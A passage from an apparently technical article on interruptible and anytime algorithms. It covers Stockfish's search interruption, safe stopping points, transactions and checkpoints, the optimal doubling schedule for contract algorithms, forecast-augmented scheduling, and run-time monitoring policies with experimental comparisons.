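Deciding which move the engine should return is harder. Stockfish searches in rounds, each looking one half-move further ahead than the last, and within a round it examines the possible moves one after another. Time may run out just after the engine has found that one move leads to being checkmated, but before it has examined the others, which might delay or avoid the checkmate. The 2025 version therefore discards such a result and goes back to the line of moves and score from the last completed round.

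That safeguard was reliable only when the engine ran as a single thread. According to a developer's note on Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1055* (2026), a stop can interrupt some of several parallel threads in the middle of a round, and their checkmate scores could still reach the final result. The correction changes the engine's move in rare cases. Another correction followed in June, more than 25 years after Meyer-Kahlen's announcement. According to a note on Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260614-0758* (2026), the engine can fall back on a move's earlier score only if it searched that move fully in the previous round. If a user asks for the eight best moves, a move that was outside the top eight in that round may have only a rough score.

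A mistake here may lose a game, but the interruption can't damage anything because the engine only proposes a move. Meyer-Kahlen's rules forbid the engine to make the move, even on its internal board, unless the interface sends a command to do so.

### Computations that change the world

Many programs also take actions, and for these it is not safe to stop at any point and return whatever has been done so far. A payroll program that stops after 120 of 300 payments leaves 180 people unpaid, and restarting it from the beginning pays 120 people twice. A bank transfer of €100 subtracts the money from one account and then adds it to another. If the program stops between these two steps, the €100 disappears, which is worse than making no transfer at all.

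The simplest protection is to respond to a stop only at safe stopping points, where everything the program has changed is consistent. The payroll program can check for a stop after each payment, but not during one. The program has to finish the current step before it stops, so the programmer should keep the time between safe points short. Safe stopping points don't protect against a power cut, or against a user who loses patience and forces the program to close.

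Some tasks also need time to reach a safe point. *Supporting Deliberative Real-Time AI Systems* (Chu, 2013), which uses robot football as a case study, describes tasks with a prologue, an optional part and an epilogue. A robot can then cut its planning short and still carry out closing steps, such as putting its foot down, but the system has to reserve time for them. If the deadline is in 100 milliseconds and the epilogue takes 10, planning has to end within 90.

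A program that is interrupted while overwriting a document may leave half of the new version followed by half of the old one. It can often avoid this by writing the new version to a temporary file and then giving that file the document's name. On most systems, renaming a file on the same disk is a single step, so other programs find either the complete old version or the complete new one. If the program is interrupted before the renaming, the old version stays in place, with at worst a stray temporary file left behind.

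Databases offer the same protection for several changes at once. A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. For the bank transfer, a program might send:

```
BEGIN;
UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance - 100 WHERE id = 'A';
UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance + 100 WHERE id = 'B';
COMMIT;
```

A typical database records the changes in a log on disk and adds a commit entry when the program reaches COMMIT. If the program stops before then, the database rolls back the transaction, restoring the old balances. If the power fails, the database reads the log when it restarts, completes every transaction that has a commit entry and reverses the rest. The user can therefore stop the program at any moment without corrupting the accounts, although stopping just before COMMIT wastes all the work in that transaction.

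For long computations, that waste can be serious. A program can limit it by saving checkpoints, complete copies of its state to which it can return. Bettati and his co-authors work out how often to save. If a task takes time τ, each checkpoint takes time c, and the program saves after every s units of work, then k failures make the total time at worst about

τ + (τ/s)c + k(s + c).

Saving checkpoints more often increases the second term and reduces the third. The total is smallest when s = √(τc/k). For a 100-minute task with one failure and checkpoints that take one minute each to save, the best interval is 10 minutes, which gives a worst case of 121 minutes. Saving every 2 minutes or every 50 minutes would raise the worst case to 153 minutes. With the 10-minute interval, a user who forces the task to stop can also resume it later and repeat at most 10 minutes of work.

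Bettati and colleagues assume that tasks don't communicate with each other, so a failure affects only the task in which it occurs. If tasks do communicate, rollback becomes much harder. Suppose a stock-control program sends an ordering program a message that a shop has run out of flour, then rolls back to a checkpoint from before that message. The ordering program may already have ordered more. Either it has to roll back as well, along with every program it has contacted since, or the flour arrives although the stock-control program has no record of the shortage.

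Rollback can't undo effects outside the system that saved the old state. It can't recall an email that someone has read, refill a hole that a machine has drilled, or make a leaked password secret again. Sometimes another action can compensate, such as a refund for a payment or a correction to an email, but the customer still went without the money until the refund, and the recipient still read the first email.

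A program can reduce the damage by holding such actions back. The payroll program can prepare all 300 payments and send them only after the user approves the complete list. Until then, the user can stop it freely. A stop can still fall between sending a payment and recording that it was sent. After a restart, the program cannot tell whether the bank received that payment, so sending it again may pay someone twice and skipping it may leave someone unpaid. The usual solution is to give each payment a unique number before sending it, so that the program can send it again and the bank can ignore the duplicate. If the bank doesn't check the numbers, somebody has to compare the payroll records with the bank statement.

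## What does it cost to make a contract algorithm interruptible?

A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance, but a program can make it interruptible by running it several times. Russell and Zilberstein suggested running it for 1 second, then restarting it from the beginning for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8 and so on, keeping the result of the longest finished run. When the user interrupts, the program drops the unfinished run and returns the stored result. The speech recogniser described earlier would have a rough transcript after 1 second, a better one after 3 and a still better one after 7.

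A program can make any contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly for longer and longer times, since it only has to start the algorithm and set its running time. This wastes some computing time. The shorter runs contribute nothing once a longer one has finished, nor does the run in progress if the user interrupts it.

### The doubling schedule and its bound

The acceleration ratio measures how much time the user loses at worst. For an interruption at time T, let ℓ(X, T) be the length of the longest run that schedule X has finished by then. The acceleration ratio is the highest value that T divided by this length can approach:

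acc(X) = sup_T T / ℓ(X, T).

Someone who knew T in advance could have spent all of it on one run. If the ratio is 4, a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing T. (The definition ignores interruptions before the first run finishes, when no schedule has an answer.)

The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run finishes, as Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, show formally. The user has then paid for nearly the whole run and gets nothing from it. Suppose each run is b times as long as the one before, so that the lengths are 1, b, b² and so on. The run of length b^k finishes at time (b^(k+1) − 1)/(b − 1), and just before that the longest finished run has length b^(k−1). Dividing one by the other gives

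T/ℓ = b²/(b − 1) − 1/((b − 1)b^(k−1)).

The last term shrinks towards zero as the runs get longer, so the acceleration ratio is b²/(b − 1). Its derivative, b(b − 2)/(b − 1)², is zero at b = 2, where the ratio reaches its minimum of 4. If the runs grow more slowly, the program spends too much time on runs that it will soon replace, and with b = 1.1 the ratio is 12.1. If they grow faster, the user is more likely to interrupt a very long run, and with b = 10 the ratio is 11.1. The ratio changes less near the minimum, and factors of 1.5 and 3 both give 4.5.

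### Why no other schedule does better

*Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing, 1999) gives the best way to sequence the runs. No schedule on one processor has a ratio below 4. Bernstein and colleagues' proof covers any number of processors and is quite short for one.

A run no longer than one that has already finished is useless, so assume that the lengths increase. Let S_k be the time at which run k finishes, so that its length is S_k − S_(k−1). If the acceleration ratio is r, an interruption just before the next run finishes requires

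S_(k+1) ≤ r(S_k − S_(k−1)).

Now let g_k = S_k/S_(k−1), the factor by which run k increases the total time. Dividing both sides by S_k gives

g_(k+1) ≤ r(1 − 1/g_k).

If r is less than 4, the right-hand side is always smaller than g_k, so the factor has to fall with every run. If r = 3.9 and the total time has just doubled, the next factors can be at most 1.95, 1.90, 1.85, 1.79, 1.72, 1.63, 1.51, 1.32 and 0.94. A factor below 1 is impossible, because it would mean that a run finished before the previous one did. Starting from a larger factor only delays this, because each factor is at least 0.049 smaller than the last. With r = 4, the factor can stay at 2 forever, as it does in the doubling schedule.

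### What a fourfold loss of time does to quality

If the user interrupts after 62.9 seconds, the 32-second run still needs another tenth of a second, so the program returns the result of the 16-second run, which finished at 31 seconds. The ratio of elapsed time to the length of the last finished run is 62.9/16, or 3.93. If quality is Q(t) = 1 − e^(−0.1t), the user gets 0.80 instead of the 0.998 that a single run of 62.9 seconds would have given. Quality falls by only about a fifth, even though about three quarters of the time is lost, because the later seconds of a long run add little.

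The loss can be larger when the interruption comes earlier. With this curve it is largest just before 15 seconds, when the user gets a quality of 0.33 instead of 0.77. If quality rises in jumps, the user can lose all of it. An algorithm that needs 20 seconds to produce anything useful would leave the user with nothing at 62.9 seconds, although a single run would have had three times as long as it needed.

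One tenth of a second later, the program would have had the result of a 32-second run, with a quality of 0.96, so it would help to show the user when the current run will finish. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) mentions schedules for soft deadlines, which give the program a grace period to finish a run after the interruption, but these don't suit a hard interrupt.

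The factor of 4 also assumes that every run starts from scratch. Bernstein and colleagues point out that some algorithms can use information from one run to speed up the next. A chess engine, for example, can start by examining the best move from the previous run. For such programs the loss is probably smaller.

### Ordinary interruptions

Few users interrupt at the worst possible moment. The doubling schedule's ratio is about 2 just after a run finishes and climbs steadily to about 4 just before the next one finishes. If the user is equally likely to interrupt at any moment over a long period, the average is 3. For a growth factor of b, López-Ortiz and colleagues' formula gives an average of b(b + 1)/(2(b − 1)). This is lowest when b is about 2.41, where the average is 2.91 and the worst case is 4.12. So doubling, which minimizes the worst case, doesn't quite minimize the average.

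A program can also choose its run lengths partly at random. *Further Connections Between Contract-Scheduling and Ray-Searching Problems* (2015) analyses a schedule with lengths b^(i+ε), where ε is a random number between 0 and 1 that the program draws once. For a single problem, its ratio is

b² ln b / (b − 1)²,

which compares T with the average length of the longest finished run. With b = 2 this is 4 ln 2, or 2.77. Whatever number the program draws, the result is still a doubling schedule with a worst case of 4. But at any given moment the longest finished run has an average length of T/2.77, as long as the user's choice of moment doesn't depend on the random number. A growth factor of 3.5 lowers the average ratio to 2.46 and raises the worst case to 4.9.

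### Several processors and several problems

With m processors, the program can have several runs in progress at once. Bernstein and colleagues assign runs to the processors in turn, making each one (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the last. They proved that no schedule beats the resulting ratio,

(m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m.

With the best schedule, the time of interruption is at worst 4 times the length of the longest finished run on one processor, 2.60 times on two, 1.87 times on four and 1.40 times on ten. With two processors, one runs the algorithm for 1, 3, 9, … seconds and the other for 1.7, 5.2, 15.6, … seconds. An interruption late in a long run on one processor therefore does less harm, because the other has finished a fairly long run more recently.

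The formula compares the schedule with a single run on one processor, so a user with ten processors uses ten times the computing power to get within a factor of 1.40 of that run. This makes sense only if the algorithm can't spread one run over several processors. If it could use all ten at full efficiency, the ordinary doubling schedule would always have finished a run equivalent to using one processor for at least 2.5 times the elapsed time.

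The ratio rises if the user may ask about any of several problems. A hospital's computer might be working on two patients when a physician asks about one of them. For n problems on m processors, the best possible ratio is

(n/m) × ((m + n)/n)^((m+n)/m).

Bernstein, Finkelstein and Zilberstein found a schedule with this ratio in 2003 and proved it optimal among schedules that take the problems in a regular order. López-Ortiz and colleagues later proved that irregular schedules can't beat it. On one processor, the ratio is 6.75 for two problems and 9.48 for three. The ratio depends only on the number of problems per processor, so four problems on two processors also give 6.75, and one processor per problem gives 4.

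Some of this slowdown comes from not knowing which patient the physician will ask about. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) compares the algorithm with an ideal one that knows the interruption time and devotes one processor entirely to the problem in question. If the physician announced the time but not the patient, the computer could give each patient half the time, for a ratio of 2. Not knowing the time accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.4.

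### Deadlines with a known distribution

Given the probability of each possible deadline and a performance profile, the program can choose the run lengths that give the highest expected quality. Zilberstein and colleagues also solved this problem. Bernstein and colleagues describe it as a Markov decision process, a model of successive choices in which each choice affects the options that follow. Here, the program chooses how long to make the next run, given the time that has passed and the best result so far.

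Suppose the user will stop the program after either 10 or 30 seconds, and quality again follows 1 − e^(−0.1t). If both times are equally likely, the best plan is a 10-second run followed by a 20-second one, with an expected quality of 0.75. A single 30-second run would average 0.48. If the chance of the earlier deadline is only 10 per cent, the best plan is a 4-second run followed by a 26-second one. If it is below about 5 per cent, the best plan is a single 30-second run, even though the user gets no result if they stop it at 10 seconds.

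Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020) object in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* that such schedules do well on average but have no worst-case guarantee. In the last case, a user who unexpectedly stopped after 29 seconds would get no result.

### Forecasts from the user

Angelopoulos and Kamali's method uses a single forecast of the interruption time and has a guarantee that holds even if the forecast is wrong. They give the example of a medical system that a physician will probably consult before a scheduled operation. The forecast could also come from a user who says, "I'll need this in about a minute."

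The program scales the doubling schedule so that a run finishes exactly at the forecast time τ. That run takes half of the elapsed time, τ/2, so the ratio of elapsed time to run length is 2. For a forecast of 60 seconds, the last three runs take 7.5, 15 and 30 seconds. If the user does stop the program at 60 seconds, the result has a quality of 0.95, while the ordinary schedule would return its 16-second result, with a quality of 0.80. The ratio is still at most 4 if the forecast is wrong.

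A user who is confident in the forecast can accept a weaker guarantee in return for a better result. With a growth factor of b, the ratio is b/(b − 1) if the forecast is right and at most b²/(b − 1) if it is wrong. Tripling the run lengths therefore gives 1.5 and 4.5. Angelopoulos and Kamali proved that if the worst case may be at most r, the best possible ratio for a correct forecast is

c_r = (r − √(r² − 4r)) / 2.

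This is 2 for r = 4, 1.38 for r = 5 and 1.13 for r = 10.

However, an interruption slightly before the forecast time removes the benefit. At 59.9 seconds the 30-second run hasn't finished, so the user gets the 15-second result and the ratio is 3.99. A late interruption does much less harm, with a ratio of 2.2 at 66 seconds. I think a program should therefore ask for the earliest time at which the user is likely to need the answer, rather than a best guess.

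Angelopoulos and Kamali build in a margin for the same reason. If the forecast is wrong by at most a fraction H, they end a run at τ(1 − H), which keeps the ratio below 2(1 + H)/(1 − H). This bound is 2.44 for errors of up to 10 per cent and 4 for errors of up to a third, at which point the forecast no longer improves the guarantee. In their simulations with errors of up to 10 per cent, the average ratio was about 2.23 with a margin of 10 per cent, 2.41 with 5 per cent and 2.85 with 30 per cent.

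They also consider users who answer yes-or-no questions. With n correct answers the ratio can fall to 2^(1+1/2^n), which is 2.83 for one question and 2.38 for two, but a single wrong answer can raise it back to 4. The user may also face an odd question, such as whether the interruption will come in one of a series of intervals like 32 to 45 seconds and 64 to 91 seconds, and anyone who could answer that could probably just name a time.

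### Several possible times

Users may have more than one stopping time in mind. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) lets the forecast be a list of k possible times. For each time, the program considers the doubling schedule in which a run finishes then, and it uses the schedule whose worst ratio over the list is lowest. That ratio is at most 2^(2−1/k), which is 2.83 for two times and 3.17 for three. If the user stops at a time not on the list, the ratio is still at most 4.

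For example, suppose the user will need the answer after either 60 or 90 seconds. If a 30-second run finishes at 60, its result is still the best one available at 90, for a ratio of 3. Finishing a run at 90 is better. The ratio is then 2 at 90 seconds and 2.67 at 60, where the program returns the result of a 22.5-second run that finished at 45.

The forecast can also be a probability distribution over interruption times. The ratio is then the average interruption time divided by the average length of the longest finished run. Some schedule with a worst case of 4 has a ratio arbitrarily close to 4 ln 2 or better, and 4 ln 2 is the same 2.77 as for the random doubling schedule. Schedules drawn at random achieve this ratio on average at every possible time, so at least one of them must do as well for the user's distribution. In simulations with a normal distribution whose standard deviation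 was 5 per cent of the mean, choosing the best of four schedules gave a ratio of 2.51.

Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, also let the user choose how much weight to give forecast errors of different sizes. Their program picks the doubling schedule whose weighted average ratio is closest to the ideal of 2. The table gives average ratios from their simulations with bell-shaped weights, which are largest for small errors.

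| Largest forecast error | Run finishes at the forecast | Run finishes at the earliest possible time | Schedule chosen with the user's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.96 | 2.50 | 2.27 |
| 33% | 2.93 | 3.00 | 2.41 |
| 40% | 2.92 | 3.29 | 2.48 |

For errors of up to 20 per cent, the chosen schedule finishes a run roughly 10 per cent before the forecast interruption time. The paper says the simulated interruptions are spread evenly over the possible range, but in that case no doubling schedule could average less than 2.5 in the first row. The figures fit interruptions that cluster around the forecast, so a user whose forecasts are often far off should expect less benefit from the schedule.

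The user can instead state how averse to risk they are. With no aversion, the program maximises the average length of the longest finished run, and with the greatest aversion it prepares for the earliest possible interruption.

Combining forecasts with randomness might help further. In *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding*, Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in which a player makes increasing bids until one reaches a hidden threshold, then pays the sum of all the bids. If the player may pay up to four times the threshold on average in the worst case, their formula gives a cost of 1.20 times the threshold when the forecast is right, compared with 2 times without randomness. The result doesn't carry over directly to contract schedules, where the relevant average is the length of the longest finished run, not a cost.

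### Changing the forecast during the run

A user may learn halfway through that there is more time. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (Angelopoulos and Simon, 2025) shows how to recalculate the schedule at the end of a run if a later forecast has arrived, without weakening the original guarantee. That guarantee must be somewhat looser than 4, because only doubling schedules achieve 4 and they allow almost no changes.

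Suppose the program triples its run lengths, which guarantees a ratio of at most 4.5, and expects an interruption at 60 seconds. At 20 seconds, it has finished a run of 13.3 seconds and is about to start one of 40. The user now says that the answer can wait until 90 seconds. Under the old plan, the best result available at 90 seconds would still come from the 40-second run, for a ratio of 2.25. If the program instead does a run of 20 seconds followed by one of 50, the second run finishes at 90 seconds and the ratio is 1.8. If the user had said 90 seconds at the start, the ratio would have been 1.5.

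Angelopoulos and Simon's method covers only postponements. A user who needs the answer sooner can still interrupt at any time, and the ratio of 4.5 limits the loss.

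## How much is lost by fixing the time in advance?

A user who sets the running time in advance can't respond to anything that happens afterwards. The program may improve its answer unusually slowly on this problem, or the user may suddenly need the answer sooner. Run-time monitoring means watching the run and repeatedly deciding whether to continue, so it allows for a response in both cases. Its advantage over a fixed time depends on how much there is to learn while the program runs.

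### When a fixed time is enough

Zilberstein proved that fixing the running time in advance is optimal under two conditions. The algorithm must have a fixed performance profile, so the user knows in advance exactly how good the answer will be after t seconds. The application must have predictable utility, meaning that someone who knows the situation at the start can calculate what an answer of any given quality will be worth at any later time. The proof is that the user can then calculate the utility of every possible stopping time before the run and choose the best one. Nothing that happens during the run can change the calculation, so there is no reason to revise the choice.

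The utility of an answer can be predictable even when much of the situation is not. In one of Zilberstein's examples, nobody can forecast the position of every car on a road, but forecasting the density of the traffic is enough if the value of an answer depends only on that. Chess is an easier case, because the position stays the same while a player thinks. But in intensive care, on the stock exchange or in a car on a motorway, events that change the value of an answer can happen at any moment, and a running time chosen in advance may turn out to be badly wrong.

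The condition on the profile probably fails more often, because many algorithms make random choices and so their progress varies even on a single problem. Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2021), in *Learning When to Quit*, ran a robot's path planner 20 times on the same map, where a wall had a narrow gap in the middle and a wide opening at one end. The planner tended to find the long way round first and the short path through the gap later. When it switched varied greatly between runs, and in some runs it may never find the gap in the time allowed.

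### A mixture of easy and hard problems

A small example shows how much value a user can lose by fixing the time in advance. As before, a perfect answer is worth 1, quality after t seconds is 1 − e^(−λt), and each second of computing subtracts 0.02 from the answer's value to the user. Half of the problems are easy, with λ = 1, and half are hard, with λ = 0.1. The user can't tell them apart in advance.

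The formula for the best stopping time gives 3.9 seconds for an easy problem and 16.1 seconds for a hard one. If the user has to choose one time for both, the best choice is where the average rate of improvement equals the cost of time:

(e^(−t) + 0.1e^(−0.1t)) / 2 = 0.02.

The solution is 9.2 seconds, more than five seconds too long for an easy problem and about seven seconds too short for a hard one.

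| Stopping time | Utility, easy problem | Utility, hard problem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for each problem (3.9 or 16.1 seconds) | 0.902 | 0.478 | 0.690 |
| Best single time (9.2 seconds) | 0.816 | 0.417 | 0.617 |

Fixing a single time in advance therefore gives 89 per cent of the ideal utility. The user can recover the rest by checking the quality once, after 1 second. It is 0.63 on an easy problem and 0.10 on a hard one, so the user can tell which kind it is and let the program run for another 2.9 seconds if it is easy or 15.1 seconds if it is hard.

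This works only if the user can recognise the quality of a result and loses less than 0.073, the difference between the two averages, by looking. At 0.02 per second, that is the loss from waiting 3.7 seconds. A person who has to stop what they are doing to read a progress display could easily lose that much. If the times in the example were hours instead of seconds, one look would be worth 3.7 hours of waiting and would still take only a few seconds, so watching a run is much more worthwhile when the run is long.

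The look doesn't have to be perfectly reliable either. Suppose it misclassifies one in ten easy problems and one in ten hard ones, and the user always acts on it. Average utility is then 0.667, still well above 0.617. If the look is wrong about a third of the time, the user would do slightly better to ignore it and stop at 9.2 seconds.

How much a fixed time loses also depends on how different the problems are. If the hard problems have λ = 0.5, the best single time gives 99 per cent of the ideal utility, because the ideal times are close together, at 3.9 seconds for the easy problems and 6.4 for the hard ones. If the hard problems have λ = 0.01, the best single time gives 96 per cent. Their solutions improve so slowly that the user should abandon them immediately, and the best single time falls to 3.5 seconds, which wastes little time on them. The loss is larger for values of λ between these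 two, when the hard problems are worth solving but need much more time than the easy ones.

A user who doesn't want to watch the program can set a quality target instead of a time. In the original example, the best target is 0.89. The program reaches it in 2.2 seconds on an easy problem and 22 seconds on a hard one, and the average utility is 0.647, which is higher than any single fixed time gives. The serious weakness of a target is that on some problems the program may take extremely long to reach it, or never reach it.

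### Stopping when the next step no longer pays

The simplest form of run-time monitoring is the one-step rule, which continues computing as long as the next step is expected to improve the result by more than the delay reduces its value. Zilberstein proved this rule optimal for very short steps if returns diminish and the loss from delay never shrinks from one step to the next. Under these conditions, if the next step isn't worth the delay, no later step can be, since it would improve the result no more and lose at least as much value to delay.

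In the example, the one-step rule stops at the ideal time in both cases. It stops once quality is rising by less than 0.02 per second, which happens after 3.9 seconds on an easy problem and 16.1 seconds on a hard one. Nobody has to classify the problem first, as long as the monitor can measure how fast quality is rising.

Hansen and Zilberstein proved a version for steps of any length. It requires that if a step isn't worth taking at some time and quality, it isn't worth taking at any later time and higher quality either. The monitor must also be able to evaluate the rule in negligible time.

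The rule can fail on a plateau, a stretch with little or no progress before a large improvement. Suppose a program plans the shifts at a factory. Its first draft has a quality of 0.4, and a minute spent rearranging it raises the quality only to 0.45. In each minute after that, the program has an even chance of finding a plan with a quality of 0.9. Each minute of computing lowers the utility by 0.1. Under the one-step rule, the program compares a utility of 0.4 now with 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 a minute later, and stops.

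Hansen and Zilberstein's solution is a monitoring policy, a table that specifies whether to stop or continue for every combination of quality and time. The value of each combination is the larger of what the user gets by stopping and what they can expect by continuing:

V(q_i, t) = max{ U(q_i, t), Σ_j Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt) V(q_j, t + Δt) }.

The calculation starts at the latest possible stopping time and works backwards, a method called dynamic programming. Suppose the factory needs its plan within three minutes. At three minutes, a plan of quality 0.9 has a utility of 0.6 and one of quality 0.45 has a utility of 0.15. If quality is still 0.45 after two minutes, stopping gives 0.25, while continuing gives an even chance of 0.6 or 0.15, an average of 0.375. After one minute, stopping gives 0.35, while continuing gives an even chance of 0.7, if the program finds the good plan by two minutes, or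 0.375 if it doesn't, an average of about 0.54. The user should therefore continue at the start, because 0.54 is better than the 0.4 available from stopping immediately, and stop as soon as the program finds the good plan.

The table takes little computation to build once the dynamic profile exists. With 20 quality levels and 100 time steps, it takes roughly 20 × 20 × 100 = 40,000 operations, all done before the run starts. During the run, the monitor only has to look up the entry for the current quality and time. The policy is optimal if checking takes no time and the prospects of improvement depend only on the current quality.

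When each check has a cost, the policy must also specify how long to wait before the next check, and whether to check then or stop without checking. Such policies range from constant monitoring to a fixed time. In the example with easy and hard problems, the user should check once if a check costs 0.05, and should fix the time at 9.2 seconds if it costs 0.1.

Some monitoring is possible with contract algorithms too. Zilberstein points out that when a contract algorithm has several stages, the quality of each stage's result becomes available when that stage ends. The system can then divide the remaining time differently among the later stages, or change the total. For example, if the second stage of the speech recogniser described earlier produces only one candidate, the recogniser could spend less time checking whether that candidate makes linguistic sense.

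### Routing trucks and scheduling jobs

Larson and Sandholm used two real planning problems to measure how much is lost by fixing the time in advance. One was the delivery problem described earlier, in which a dispatch centre wants to minimise the distance its trucks drive. The other was scheduling 100 jobs on a factory machine. Each job had a due date and a weight, and the time needed to set up the machine for it depended on which job came before. The aim was to minimise weighted tardiness, which is each job's lateness multiplied by its weight, summed over all jobs.

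They built their profiles from 1,000 runs on delivery problems and 10,000 on scheduling problems, then tested three ways of stopping on 500 and 5,000 new problems:

- a fixed time, chosen from the average profile;
- a monitor that used Hansen and Zilberstein's policy, with forecasts based on current quality alone;
- a monitor that used a profile tree, with forecasts based on the whole history of the run.

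The benchmark was the best stopping point in hindsight. For each test problem, they found the point in the complete run with the lowest total, which was the driven distance or weighted tardiness plus a penalty for each step of computing. They divided this lowest total by each method's total and averaged the results. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to roughly twice the lowest total. No real method could expect to score 1 on every problem, because it would have to know in advance how the run would go.

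Further runs of the test varied the penalty for each step of computing, from zero to a million in routing and from zero to 100,000 in scheduling. All the methods did almost perfectly at both extremes, since it was obviously best to compute to the end when the penalty was lowest and not to compute at all when it was highest. In between, their performance differed greatly.

| Method | Scheduling, lowest score | Routing, lowest score |
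|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Monitor using current quality | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Monitor using a profile tree | about 0.99 | 0.93 |

A fixed time scored between 0.95 and 1.00 in scheduling, so monitoring could hardly improve on it. In routing its score fell as low as 0.68, which means its cost was nearly one and a half times the lowest. Larson and Sandholm suggest that the best stopping time varied less between scheduling problems, so the best time for the average run also suited most individual runs. In the example above, a single time also did well when the problems were similar.

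The monitor that used current quality did far worse than a fixed time at its lowest points, because it often computed for much too long. It couldn't distinguish a run that had stopped improving from one at the same quality that would still improve. If quality stays the same, the forecast doesn't change, and if the time penalty for each step is also constant, a policy that continues at one step will normally continue at the next, until the end of the table is near. The monitor may therefore use nearly all the available time on a run that never improves again.

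With a penalty of 100,000 per step, running all 1,943 steps of a delivery problem adds 194 million. Most routes in the runs that Larson and Sandholm plot are about 15 to 25 million units long, so even the starting plan would probably have been much better. Fixing the time in advance prevents this because it caps the total penalty.

Part of the problem may be how Larson and Sandholm measured quality. They gave the monitor the total driven distance, which is a poor basis for forecasts for the same reason that the length of a salesman's tour is. A proven limit on the error might have worked better, though a stalled run would still get the same forecast at every step.

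The profile tree avoids this problem because its forecast changes as a run stalls. Adding other facts about the solution, such as how unevenly the deliveries were spread across the trucks, helped only slightly, with the largest gain being from 0.94 to 0.97. With as few as 50 training problems, all three methods did worse, but their ranking stayed the same.

### Planning a robot's path

Sung and his co-authors also compared a fixed time with several monitors, using three path planners on five kinds of maps. Utility was wq − (1 − w)t, where quality q and time t both run from 0 to 1 and the user chooses the weight w. Both q and t were 0 when the planner found its first complete path, so stopping then gave a utility of zero.

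The table shows average utility for RRT*, a planner that builds paths from a growing tree of random movements. The policy monitor follows Hansen and Zilberstein's method, except that its forecasts also use the solution quality from one step earlier. The neural network learned when to stop from past runs for which the researchers had worked out the best stopping time.

| Weight on quality | Best in hindsight | Neural network | Policy monitor | Fixed time | Quality target |
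|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.677 | 0.670 | 0.663 | 0.575 | 0.634 |
| 0.6 | 0.442 | 0.401 | 0.414 | 0.341 | 0.337 |
| 0.4 | 0.244 | 0.191 | 0.168 | 0.176 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.031 | 0.072 | −0.283 |

Across all three planners, stopping at a fixed time gave between 72 and 92 per cent of the best utility possible in hindsight, and the best monitor in each case gave between 80 and 99 per cent. Monitoring helped most when quality mattered more than time. When time mattered more, the neural network was hardly better than a fixed time and the policy monitor was clearly worse, which Sung and colleagues attribute to the large amount of data the policy monitor needs to estimate its forecasts. Their fixed time was the average of the best stopping times in the training runs. That isn't necessarily the single time with the highest average utility, so a more careful choice might have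 narrowed the gap.

Stopping at the quality target beat stopping at the fixed time when quality had a weight of 0.8. With a weight of 0.2, it did much worse than stopping at once, presumably because the planner kept running on maps where it couldn't reach the target. A user who sets a target should therefore also set a time limit, as the transport firm did with its solver.

Quality isn't recognisable in these problems, because the planner doesn't know the length of the shortest path. Sung and his co-authors trained another neural network to estimate this length from a picture of the map. In one group of maps, monitoring gave an average utility of 0.63 when they supplied the true shortest length, 0.58 with the network's estimate and 0.39 when they used the straight-line distance from start to goal. The monitor was otherwise the same, so a poor estimate of quality alone can cancel the benefit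 of monitoring.

### Forecasts from the current run

All these monitors need hundreds or thousands of earlier runs, but Svegliato and colleagues tested a method that needs none. Every tenth of a second, their program fits a curve to the qualities observed so far in the current run and extends it to predict later quality. It stops when no future point on the curve has a higher predicted utility than the current answer. The curve must have the right general shape. They mostly used the arctangent function, which flattens out as an algorithm with diminishing returns does. Early forecasts can be poor, but they improve as the run continues. In tests on the travelling salesman problem, the largest error was just under 21 per cent at its worst and later fell below 7 per cent.

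They compared this with Hansen and Zilberstein's methods, which used profiles from earlier runs. On travelling salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, their program lost 1.1 to 1.6 per cent of the best possible utility, while Hansen and Zilberstein's monitoring policy lost 1.8 to 3.7 per cent. Both methods look beyond the next step. With the one-step rule, the losses were 14 to 37 per cent using the fitted curve and 34 to 57 per cent using the profile, so looking further ahead mattered much more than the source of the forecast.

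Progress was smoother on a simulated robot, where the planner gradually made a path safer. With the fitted curve, the one-step rule gave a utility of 85.6 on a map of an office, close to the 88.4 from looking further ahead, as one would expect from Zilberstein's theorem. The monitoring policy based on earlier runs gave 79.1 on the office map and only 56.0 on one map of a coal mine, where the fitted curve gave 87.9. Progress varied greatly between start positions, so the average behaviour of earlier runs was a poor guide.

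These tests show which monitor is better, but they didn't include a fixed time budget, so they don't measure how much any monitor gains over one. A smooth curve also can't predict a sudden jump, so Sung and his co-authors rejected the method for their own planners.

A monitor can also learn when to stop by trial and error. Svegliato, Sharma and Zilberstein, in *A Model-Free Approach to Meta-Level Control of Anytime Planning*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions and adjusts them according to the utility they bring. After 5,000 practice problems, monitors that stored a separate value for each combination of quality and time lost 9 to 26 per cent on salesman problems, while monitors that learned a smooth function of quality and time lost 2 to 7 per cent. A monitoring policy calculated from a profile lost 9 to 15 per cent on the same problems, so whether learning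 did better than calculation depended mainly on how the program stored what it had learned.

### Playing against the clock

In game-playing, the rules or the user set the total time, and the program decides how to divide it among the moves. That makes game programs a good test of how much a program can gain within a budget it can't change.

In *Time Management for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to the Game of Go*, Huang, Coulom and Lin gave their program Erica 40 seconds per game on the full-sized board, always against GNU Go, an older program, at a fixed level. Erica uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games from the current position and chooses the move it has tried most often. The search can be interrupted after any simulated game.

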